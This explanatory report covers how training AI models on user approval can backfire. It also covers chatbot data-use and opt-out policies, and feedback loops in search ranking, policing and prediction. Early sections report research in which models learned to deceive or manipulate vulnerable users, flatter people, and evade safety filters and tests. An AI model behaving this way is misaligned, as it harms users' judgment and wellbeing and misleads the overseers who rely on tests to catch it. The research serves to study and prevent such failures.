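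In the main version of this experiment, the user descriptions made vulnerable users easy to spot. The effect persisted when the researchers no longer told the model that those users were gullible, so the model could work from less obvious cues. Real assistants get plenty of cues from long conversations and from memory of earlier ones. Paid annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model whose replies they judge, so it can learn what pleases them on average but can't easily tailor its behaviour to the most suggestible of them. In this respect, feedback from real use is riskier than paid annotation.

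The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user. Quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit. Harmful motives without this justification were rare. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

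### Competing for an audience

Training can also reward dishonesty when nobody in the audience wants to be misled. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real US candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the messages the majority chose. A second method also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave.

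The models' prompts included an instruction to remain truthful. After training, one pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article had said at least 78.

The table gives the share of messages that an OpenAI model flagged as problematic before and after training with the second method.

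| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

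El and Zou report in their abstract that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%. This figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate fell. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from the first training method and the 14% rise from the second. The first method increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

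Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 items per task, so if they checked one message per item, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 to about 13. Nine of the ten comparisons went in the same direction, which suggests a real tendency, but only Qwen's increase in disinformation is large enough to be convincing by itself.

The gains in persuasiveness were also modest. The trained Qwen's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The researchers repeated one test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So training a model with simulated customers can make it write pitches that real people like better, although the test doesn't show that people favoured the misleading ones.

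### What flattery does to people

These experiments show that models can learn to please an audience, but because the users were simulated, they can't show whether flattery harms real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of flattery on 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. On statements that described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. In one case reproduced by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to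 leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

In two experiments, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. All three gave similar results, and the effects on judgment were weakest in the live conversations:

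| After a live conversation with the flattering model | Change relative to the critical model |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% |

The last two rows show why an operator that trains on approval might produce a sycophantic model. People gave higher ratings to the model that left them less willing to repair a relationship, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told that a person had written the same reply, but it influenced both groups equally. A warmer or more neutral tone didn't significantly change people's judgments either, so making a sycophantic model less gushing probably wouldn't remove the harm.

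The design has some weaknesses. Every reply either backed the user or disapproved, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. This makes it unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Some of the people who discussed their own conflicts may also have been in the right. The researchers measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not what they did later.

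Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their study doesn't test this, since it compares finished models. Sycophancy could also come from the web text that models learn from first, or from paid annotators who like agreement as much as users do. But the experiments show that users' ratings would reward sycophancy.

### Engagement and stated wishes on Twitter

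The best place to look for evidence about engagement in a real product is social media, where companies have long ranked posts by how likely people are to react to them. In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, which were shown in random order.

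The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than ordinary tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ordinary tweets varied). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would therefore have concluded that people wanted more of the algorithm's political tweets, contrary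 to what they said.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit covered only two weeks and measured people's feelings right after they read each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

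A chat model trained on engagement could drift further than a ranking algorithm, because it can write whatever gets the most engagement from each user. Twitter's algorithm could only choose among tweets people had already written.

### What users' reactions are good for

Operators still have good reason to pay attention to their users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and users try things that no tester thought of. Real conversations helped Meta improve BlenderBot's safety filter and reduce needless refusals by its AI characters. Cautious reviewers might have left those refusals alone, since a refusal rarely looks dangerous.

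The GPT-4o episode also supports this. The automated tests had missed the sycophancy, but OpenAI recognised it after two days of watching how people used the model and what they said about it. OpenAI also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier.

In most of these cases, the company used people's reactions to find a fault, then someone decided what a better reply would look like. This is safer than using the reactions as a reward, because a person can notice when a popular reply is bad. It also costs more and gives the company's staff more influence over the result.

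Setting λ to zero wouldn't solve the problem either. The example assumed that the operator knows each reply's true quality, but in practice the quality score comes from annotators or another model, and training can exploit that score too. Meta's version 12 over-optimised a reward model that had learned mainly from paid annotators, not from users' thumbs ratings. An operator with two imperfect measures can at least check each against the other.

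### Asking later

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with mistakes that users later discover. A traveller who gave a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation would rate it very differently at the airport. A person who felt supported during an argument might reconsider a week later.

Delayed ratings have practical drawbacks. Few people will answer a survey about last week's conversation, and those who do may be unusual. It's also hard to know which of 50 replies led to a good or bad rating. Users never discover some errors, such as a missed tax deduction.

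Instead of surveying users, an operator could measure whether they come back. Some researchers have proposed this for recommendation systems, on the theory that people return to products they value on reflection. The experiments on flattery suggest it would work badly for personal advice, because people were 13% more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

Asking people what they want is more direct, and Milli and colleagues simulated what would happen if Twitter did so. They picked the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the person had judged. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

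When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, readers saw much less of it and didn't see more tweets from their own side. The improvement came from a value the researchers had added, not from the participants' answers alone. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it can't show how either method would work across a whole platform.

### Filters and tests

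Operators could instead keep training on approval and try to remove the harmful results. Williams and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour.

In the second, before training, another language model read each conversation and removed those that looked harmful. This often helped, but in the booking scenario it made the problem harder to detect. The filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and more often steered users away from booking. An operator that counted only false claims would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

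Tests before release can fail in a similar way. The manipulative models scored about the same as the original on two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and there was no difference when only 2% of users had been vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did little to improve the model's behaviour in the therapy scenario, so the better scores could give an operator false confidence.

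A large part of the problem is that averages can hide bad behaviour towards a small group of users. If a model treats 2% of users badly every time and everyone else well, a test on randomly chosen users will find bad behaviour in 2% of conversations. A company that accepts anything below 5% would release the model. A better test would be to send the same request many times with different details about the user and look for changes in the advice. Williams and colleagues found stark differences when they compared replies in this way.

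Such tests work best when they resemble the conversations the model was trained on, because it learned the behaviour from them. Usually only the operator has those conversations. Outside testers can still use public material, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts. They would probably have detected sycophancy as indiscriminate as the April update's, but would find it much harder to detect a model that flatters only certain users.

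### Written specifications

An operator can also write down how its model should behave, then train and test the model against that document. Staff then have a reason to reject a model that users like, and outsiders can hold the company to what it wrote. But the document has no effect unless the company applies it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI released a sycophantic update anyway because it had no test that would have shown the conflict.

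OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails users where they most need its abilities. The passage also warns against the opposite error, in which a model acts on its own unstated guess about what someone "really" wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it should not treat its guess about their later regret as a decision they have already made.

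That distinction makes reflective preferences harder to use. An operator that trains on what people would approve of after careful thought has to predict that approval for most conversations, because it can't ask everyone. If the model acts on those predictions without telling the user, it does what the Spec warns against. The model can avoid this by raising the consideration with the user and letting them choose, though some users will give that reply a thumbs-down.

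The revision also covers the cues a model could use to flatter people selectively. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one just because it guesses the user would like it, as Lin reports in *OpenAI Updates Its GPT Model Behaviour Guidelines* (2026, in Chinese). A model that followed this rule would not infer people's opinions from their questions and then agree with them, as the model in the political experiment did.

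Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. Sycophancy produces many such cases. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't praise a plan to forge a signature, but it's less clear how bluntly it should criticise a grieving person's poem.

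OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them do so, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI Restructures Its AI Model Guidelines* (2026, in Chinese). If it rewards compliance with the Spec, as it did in 2025, it still has to decide how much weight to give that reward relative to users' approval.

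## Whose data is used: defaults, opt-outs and excluded customers

An operator that trains a model on users' approval can learn only from the users whose conversations it may use. Whether it may use someone's conversations depends mainly on whether they have a personal or a business account, and on how they have set one or two privacy options. Companies wrote these rules to deal with privacy and contracts, but the rules also affect what a model learns, because people who opt out, or whose employer's contract forbids training, may want different things from an assistant than the people whose conversations are used.

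### What the companies may train on

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, four appeared to include children's chats, and some kept chats indefinitely.

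Paying for an assistant doesn't keep a person's conversations out of training. ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans have the same default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) notes that Google's help pages for Gemini don't distinguish free from paid plans either.

A business contract usually keeps a customer's data out of training. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (which developers use to build its models into their own products) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar it from training on business customers' content, although a customer can allow this by joining a programme described in the *Service Specific Terms*.

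| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Training on by default | User chooses; in the 2025 pop-up the switch was already on | Training on by default for adults |
| What opting out covers | New conversations | Old and new conversations, but not models already trained or in training | Future conversations |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Not used | Not used to improve Claude | Not used |
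| Business customers | Excluded unless they opt in | Excluded unless they opt in | Separate terms may apply; administrators control the settings |

The companies also keep conversations for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, if the user allows training. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But it keeps chats that a human reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

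Meta's rules depend on where a user is. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes a form for objecting to Meta's use of personal information for AI. The option appeared in her settings when she connected through London but not from the United States. Even through London, the form refused her American account. Some British and European users said Meta had approved their objections.

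Meta also gives some business customers less protection than OpenAI and Anthropic give theirs. In October 2026 it published terms that would have let it train on websites linked to companies' Facebook and Instagram accounts. After complaints, it removed the word "train" and limited the permission to advertising and business products. Cole thinks the wording still gives Meta a lot of discretion.

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also collect conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out.

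### What opting out leaves in

People who have opted out still contribute some data when they send feedback. For OpenAI, this is the conversation they rated. If someone has turned off Keep Activity, the setting that has controlled training on Gemini chats, and then sends feedback, Google also collects their chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files. Someone who reports a bad recipe in the evening could therefore also send Google a question they asked about a rash that morning.

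Safety review is another exception. Anthropic may train its safety team's models on conversations it flags for possible misuse, regardless of the user's choice about training. The models that detect misuse can therefore learn from a wider range of people than Claude does. Anthropic keeps conversations that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the scores those systems gave them for up to seven years.

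Google's notice adds that a user's Gemini settings don't control whether Google turns their chats into anonymised data to improve its services. This weakens the opt-out, but it also lets Google learn something from people who opt out.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that before August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. On 28 August, Anthropic announced that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow it. The change also covered people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, through those plans, but not business, government, education or API customers.

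Existing users saw a pop-up window with a large black "Accept" button and a faint "Not now" button. Below the new terms was a small switch for training, already on, next to the words "You can help improve Claude". BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explains that declining meant turning off the switch and then pressing "Accept". Users who pressed "Accept" without turning off the switch agreed to training as well as to the terms.

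Users first had until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to choose whether to let Anthropic use their data. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The permission covered new chats and any old ones the user resumed, and it extended data storage from 30 days to five years. New users chose when they signed up, and everyone could change their choice later. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) said the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

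The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* called the pop-up manipulative. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The article argued that a switch set to "on" by default is not valid consent under European privacy law. That objection applies if a company relies on consent, but companies sometimes claim another legal basis. Google, for example, says that using Gemini chats to improve its models in the EU and UK serves its legitimate interests.

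Wheeler describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic said it was giving users a choice. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic did ask every user, whereas OpenAI had quietly made training the default from the start, as The Decoder acknowledges. But Anthropic also preselected the option to share data. People who clicked through quickly therefore had their data included, while those who read the window carefully were more likely to opt out, so the design probably selected for inattentive users as well as willing ones.

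### Google and the price of opting out

Until late 2026, people who wanted to keep their Gemini chats out of training had to give up their chat history. A translator who reuses instructions from last month's chats might have allowed training just to keep those chats. In November, Google announced separate settings for history and training, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. The same update extended how long Google stores chats when history is off, from 72 hours to about two months.

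Google had made a similar arrangement for search. Over the summer of 2026 it emailed users to say it would train models on their histories from Search, Maps, Flights, Hotels, Shopping, Translate and News. The subject line didn't mention AI, and many people missed the message. Users could opt out only by switching off their search history. Smalley's *Google to stop blocking search history* (2026) reports that Google dropped this condition on 30 November. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) lists Search, Maps and Shopping as services whose history people can keep while opting out of training. Smalley says it is unclear whether the change covers the other services. The new setting will take months to reach everyone.

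Both changes should lead more people to opt out, especially those who depend on their history. These people are often regular users with long projects, so the share of longer, more demanding conversations that Google loses may be larger than the share of users who opt out.

### From shares of use to shares of training data

A simple formula shows how such rules change the mix. Suppose group *i* accounts for a share *s*_i of all conversations, and each of its conversations has a chance *q*_i of entering the training data. The group's share of the training data is then

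*t*_i = *s*_i*q*_i / Σ_j *s*_j*q*_j

The numerator is the group's share of use times its chance of inclusion. Dividing by the total for all groups makes the resulting shares add up to 100%.

Take 100 conversations, of which 40 come from businesses whose contracts exclude them. Another 20 come from privacy-minded consumers, half of whom opt out, and 40 from other consumers, a tenth of whom opt out. (Opt-out rates aren't public, so these are invented.)

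| Group | Conversations | Chance of inclusion | Included | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Privacy-minded consumers | 20 | 50% | 10 | 22% |
| Other consumers | 40 | 90% | 36 | 78% |

Privacy-minded people account for 33% of consumer use but only 22% of the training data. That is still slightly more than their 20% share of all use, because business data is excluded. Other consumers' share nearly doubles, from 40% of all use to 78% of the training data. In this example, excluding businesses changes the mix more than the opt-outs do.

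The distortion comes from groups opting out at different rates. If half of each consumer group opted out, the operator would have fewer conversations but the same mix of consumers. Suppose instead that training is off by default, and 2% of privacy-minded consumers turn it on, compared with 10% of other consumers. An average of 4.4 of the 60 consumer conversations would remain, with 9% of them from privacy-minded people. That default would protect far more people but make the training set less representative.

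A drop in the share of privacy-minded consumers from 33% to 22% can change what a model learns when opinion is divided. Often it won't matter, because nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as correct arithmetic. But suppose users compare two replies, one of which mentions something they said in an earlier chat. If 90% of privacy-minded consumers and 35% of other consumers prefer the reply that doesn't mention it, that reply is preferred by 53% of all consumers but only 47% of those in the training data. A reward model trained on these comparisons would give the higher score to the reply that mentions the earlier chat, which most consumers don't want.

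Consent is only one part of *q*. Operators also remove personal details before training, which probably affects conversations about health or family more than those about spreadsheets. Jennifer King, who led the study of privacy policies, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove or how they clean the data. Operators can then set quotas, as Meta did for its AI characters, so the final mix depends on their decisions as well as users' choices.

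### Who gives feedback

If an operator trains on ratings, the data comes from an even smaller group of people, because few give any. Little is known publicly about who gives ratings.

How often people rate conversations could matter more than opt-outs do. Continuing the example, suppose privacy-minded consumers rate 1% of their included conversations and other consumers rate 2%. The privacy-minded then supply only 12% of the rated conversations, though they account for 33% of use, because the effects of opting out and rating less often multiply. The exception for feedback has the opposite effect because it includes rated conversations from people who have opted out. These will usually be few, and they show only what those people think of answers that prompted them to give feedback.

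Work done on personal accounts similarly offsets part of the business exclusion. A freelance programmer who uses Claude Code on a Pro plan may contribute code, while a bank with a commercial contract does not. If operators use this work in place of the excluded business data, their models will probably learn more about how individuals and very small firms work than about large organisations.

### Whose preferences models have reflected

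Research on whose views models reflect started with paid annotation. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained on human feedback had moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65.

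Those models are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They still show that replacing users with annotators doesn't automatically make a model more representative, because the feedback behind such models came largely from paid workers. The study also can't separate the effect of the annotators' own opinions from that of the instructions they followed.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described their backgrounds and values, talked to 21 models and rated the responses. The topics they chose and the models they rated highest varied with their backgrounds. Two operators with equally good methods but different raters could therefore reach different conclusions about which model to release. Most of the conversations were in English and the participants came from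 an online research panel, so people who speak little English or rarely go online were barely represented.

Another obstacle is that a rating can only show which of the offered responses someone prefers. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses. If a model offers two versions of the same secular, individualistic advice about a family dispute, someone who would have preferred advice based on duty to parents can only pick the less bad one. The data then records that choice, but not the preference for advice based on duty.

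The researchers therefore prompted models to write varied responses, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries. Ordinary deployment data has the same problem as their original comparisons, because users react only to what the current model writes. An operator could recruit a perfectly balanced set of users and still miss a preference that none of its model's replies satisfies.

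### Reweighting

The standard correction for unequal inclusion is to weight each conversation by 1/*q*, as pollsters do when few young people answer the phone. In the example, each privacy-minded conversation counts as 2 and each of the others as about 1.11. The ten remaining privacy-minded conversations then stand for the original 20, and the group's share returns to 33%. Weighting loses little statistical information, since the 46 weighted conversations carry about as much as 43 equally weighted ones.

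If training is off by default, much more information is lost. Out of 10,000 conversations, 440 would remain, including 40 from privacy-minded people. Each of those 40 would have to stand for 50 conversations, and the whole set would carry about as much information as 257 equally weighted ones. A single unusual person could noticeably affect what the model learned about privacy-minded people.

Reweighting can't help with businesses at all. Their chance of inclusion is zero, and no weight turns zero conversations into 40.

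It also assumes that the people who stay resemble the people who leave. The privacy-minded consumers who didn't opt out may have had fewer sensitive conversations, so counting theirs twice wouldn't make up for the ones that are missing. Temporary chats make this worse. King recommends them to people worried about privacy, and someone who follows her advice might use a temporary chat to ask about depression and an ordinary one to make a packing list. The operator would then have plenty of data from that person, but none on the subject where a bad answer could do the most harm.

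Finally, the operator has to know which group each user belongs to and how many in each group opted out. It can learn some of this from coarse facts such as country, language and type of plan. To weight by age, religion or attitudes to privacy, it would have to ask users or infer these traits from their chats, and the people it most needs to know about are the least likely to agree to either.

### Paid panels

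An operator can use a paid panel, whose members know what they are sharing, to collect data from groups that reweighting can't reach, as Meta did with its extra comparisons for Hindi. It can hire accountants to try typical accounting tasks, recruit people over 65, or ask people who have opted out to join a short study with clear terms.

But panels are weaker at discovering what people need. A hired accountant can judge whether a reply about tax is correct, but may not think of the questions that real clients ask just before a deadline. People who join panels also differ from those who don't, and they have less at stake in the answers than real users do. An operator can reduce these problems by using real prompts from people who allow it, then having a broader panel judge the responses. This still leaves out subjects that people discuss only in private.

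The strongest argument for privacy, despite these drawbacks, is that operators can repair much of the damage. They can measure quality separately for each group and pay for more data where quality is poor, while a user can't withdraw a conversation from a model that has already learned from it. At Anthropic, for example, turning off training stops future use of a user's data but doesn't change existing models. The argument is weaker for small groups with unusual needs, such as people with rare illnesses, because paying a panel of them to provide data is expensive and a few missing conversations may be most of the evidence.

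Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't ensure that a model serves everyone. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the reward model will score short answers higher, and reinforcement learning will push the model towards giving them to everybody, including the 40% who don't want them. An assistant could learn each person's preference from past chats, but privacy-minded users may not allow that. Those who want longer answers would then have to ask each time or put the request in their settings.

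## How a system's own outputs bias the data it learns from

Users can react only to what a system shows them, so even data from a perfectly representative group can reinforce an early mistake. If a search engine ranks a good page at number 40, hardly anyone sees it, and the resulting lack of clicks looks like evidence that it belongs there.

### Position bias

Suppose two search results are equally relevant, so each gets a click from half of the people who look at it. People look at the upper result 80% of the time and at the lower one 40% of the time. The upper result then gets a click in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of searches and the lower one in 20%. An engine that uses raw click rates to measure relevance will rate the upper result twice as high. Dividing each click rate by the chance that people looked gives the correct value of 0.5 for both results (0.40/0.80 and 0.20/0.40).

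*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) turned this into a training method. It weights each click by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a user looks at that position, just as weighting conversations by 1/*q* corrects for opt-outs. In simulations, a ranking trained this way kept improving with more clicks and approached the quality of one trained on complete expert labels. A ranking trained on raw clicks barely improved, because more clicks reduce random error but not the bias they all share.

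As with opt-outs, weighting can't help where the chance is zero. The operator also has to know how likely people are to look at each position. Joachims and colleagues estimated this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21, then compared how often people clicked the same result in each place. If a result gets 30 clicks at the top and 12 at position five from the same number of searches, people look at position five about 40% as often as the top. A ranking trained on three weeks of weighted clicks significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned one.

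Weighting clicks can also make a ranking worse. When clicks are scarce, a few with large weights can dominate, and in the simulations unweighted clicks worked better on small datasets. Underestimating how often users look at a rarely viewed position is particularly harmful. If the operator assumes 2% of users look there when 10% do, each click counts 50 times instead of 10. Capping the weights helps with both problems.

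Results from a much larger search engine, China's Baidu, were less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) applied the standard corrections to Baidu's logs, where position bias was clearly present. The corrections made models better at predicting clicks but didn't consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. One possible reason is that people also click top results because they trust the engine to put the best ones first, and dividing by the chance that a user looked at a result doesn't remove that effect. The experts may also have valued different things than users did, in which case the corrections could have worked better than the experts' ratings suggest.

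A good search engine can make it harder to tell whether a page gets clicks because of its quality or its position, because the engine has little reason to move results around. Suppose one page always comes first and gets clicks in 40% of searches, while another always comes second and gets 20%. The second page may be half as good, or it may be equally good but half as visible because of its position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves that a type of ranking model popular in industry can separate these explanations only if some results, or at least similar ones, appear in different positions. The paper also shows that when the model describes users' behaviour wrongly, the existing ranking can amplify the error.

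### Predictive policing

The loop is stronger when the system gets no data from the places it doesn't choose. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers discover then enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the district it represents. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

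Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols should be proportional to crime, B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. When patrols are split evenly, B supplies 52.4% of new records. But those records gradually raise B's share of patrols, and once that share reaches 52.4%, B supplies 54.8% of new records. Whatever the split, B's share of new records is higher than its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. If the two districts have identical crime rates, the split settles at a random level that depends on the initial records, rather than at an even split.

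Their remedy is to discard some of what the officer discovers. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Let *x* be A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B the two crime rates. New records then arrive at these rates:

from A: *x* × λ_A × (1 − *x*)

from B: (1 − *x*) × λ_B × *x*

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears in both, so it cancels, and the ratio of new records is λ_A to λ_B no matter where the officer usually goes. As with clicks, the correction gives less weight to data from the places the system observes most.

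Ensign and colleagues tested this using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, one of which should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The urn model sent all patrols there without the correction, but settled near the right share with it. The researchers also ran a simulation with the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product. Its predictions fluctuated wildly between runs, but stayed around the correct share once its input was filtered in the same way.

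Data that doesn't depend on where the officer is, such as crimes that residents report, also limits the runaway but leaves some error. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the researchers' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives 59.9%, compared with the correct 56.7%.

These results assume that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how many occur. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If so, their correction might not work. The simulations also don't show that runaway feedback occurred in any real city's patrols.

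### Performative prediction

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. Some predictions also change the outcome. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such cases.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce when an operator uses that model. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a data point *z*. Each round of retraining chooses

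θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data from *D*(θ_current)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model.

The paper's biased-coin example can be adapted to loans. Suppose that 70% of a very risky group would default if the bank predicted 50%, and that each 10 points added to the prediction raise the true rate by 2 points. If the bank predicts 70%, 74% will default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the default rate. The bank's records would show a well-calibrated model, but not that a lower prediction would have led to fewer defaults.

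The stable model, with an average squared error of 0.1875, isn't the most accurate one. If the bank predicted an 83% chance of default, about 77% of borrowers would default and the error would fall to 0.183, because the harsher prediction makes the outcome more certain. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore do better by causing more defaults. Neither stability nor accuracy measures whether the borrowers are better off.

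Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least a certain amount, γ (strong convexity). Its slope must not change faster than a limit, β, when the model or the data changes (joint smoothness). Finally, people must not react too strongly. If ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, convergence requires

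ε < γ/β

Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least a fixed factor. In the loan example, the distance shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

If people react too strongly to a system's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, a navigation app might predict a clear road, send everyone there and cause a jam. After retraining on that data, it would predict a jam, everyone would stay away, and the road would be clear again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates forever in the same way.

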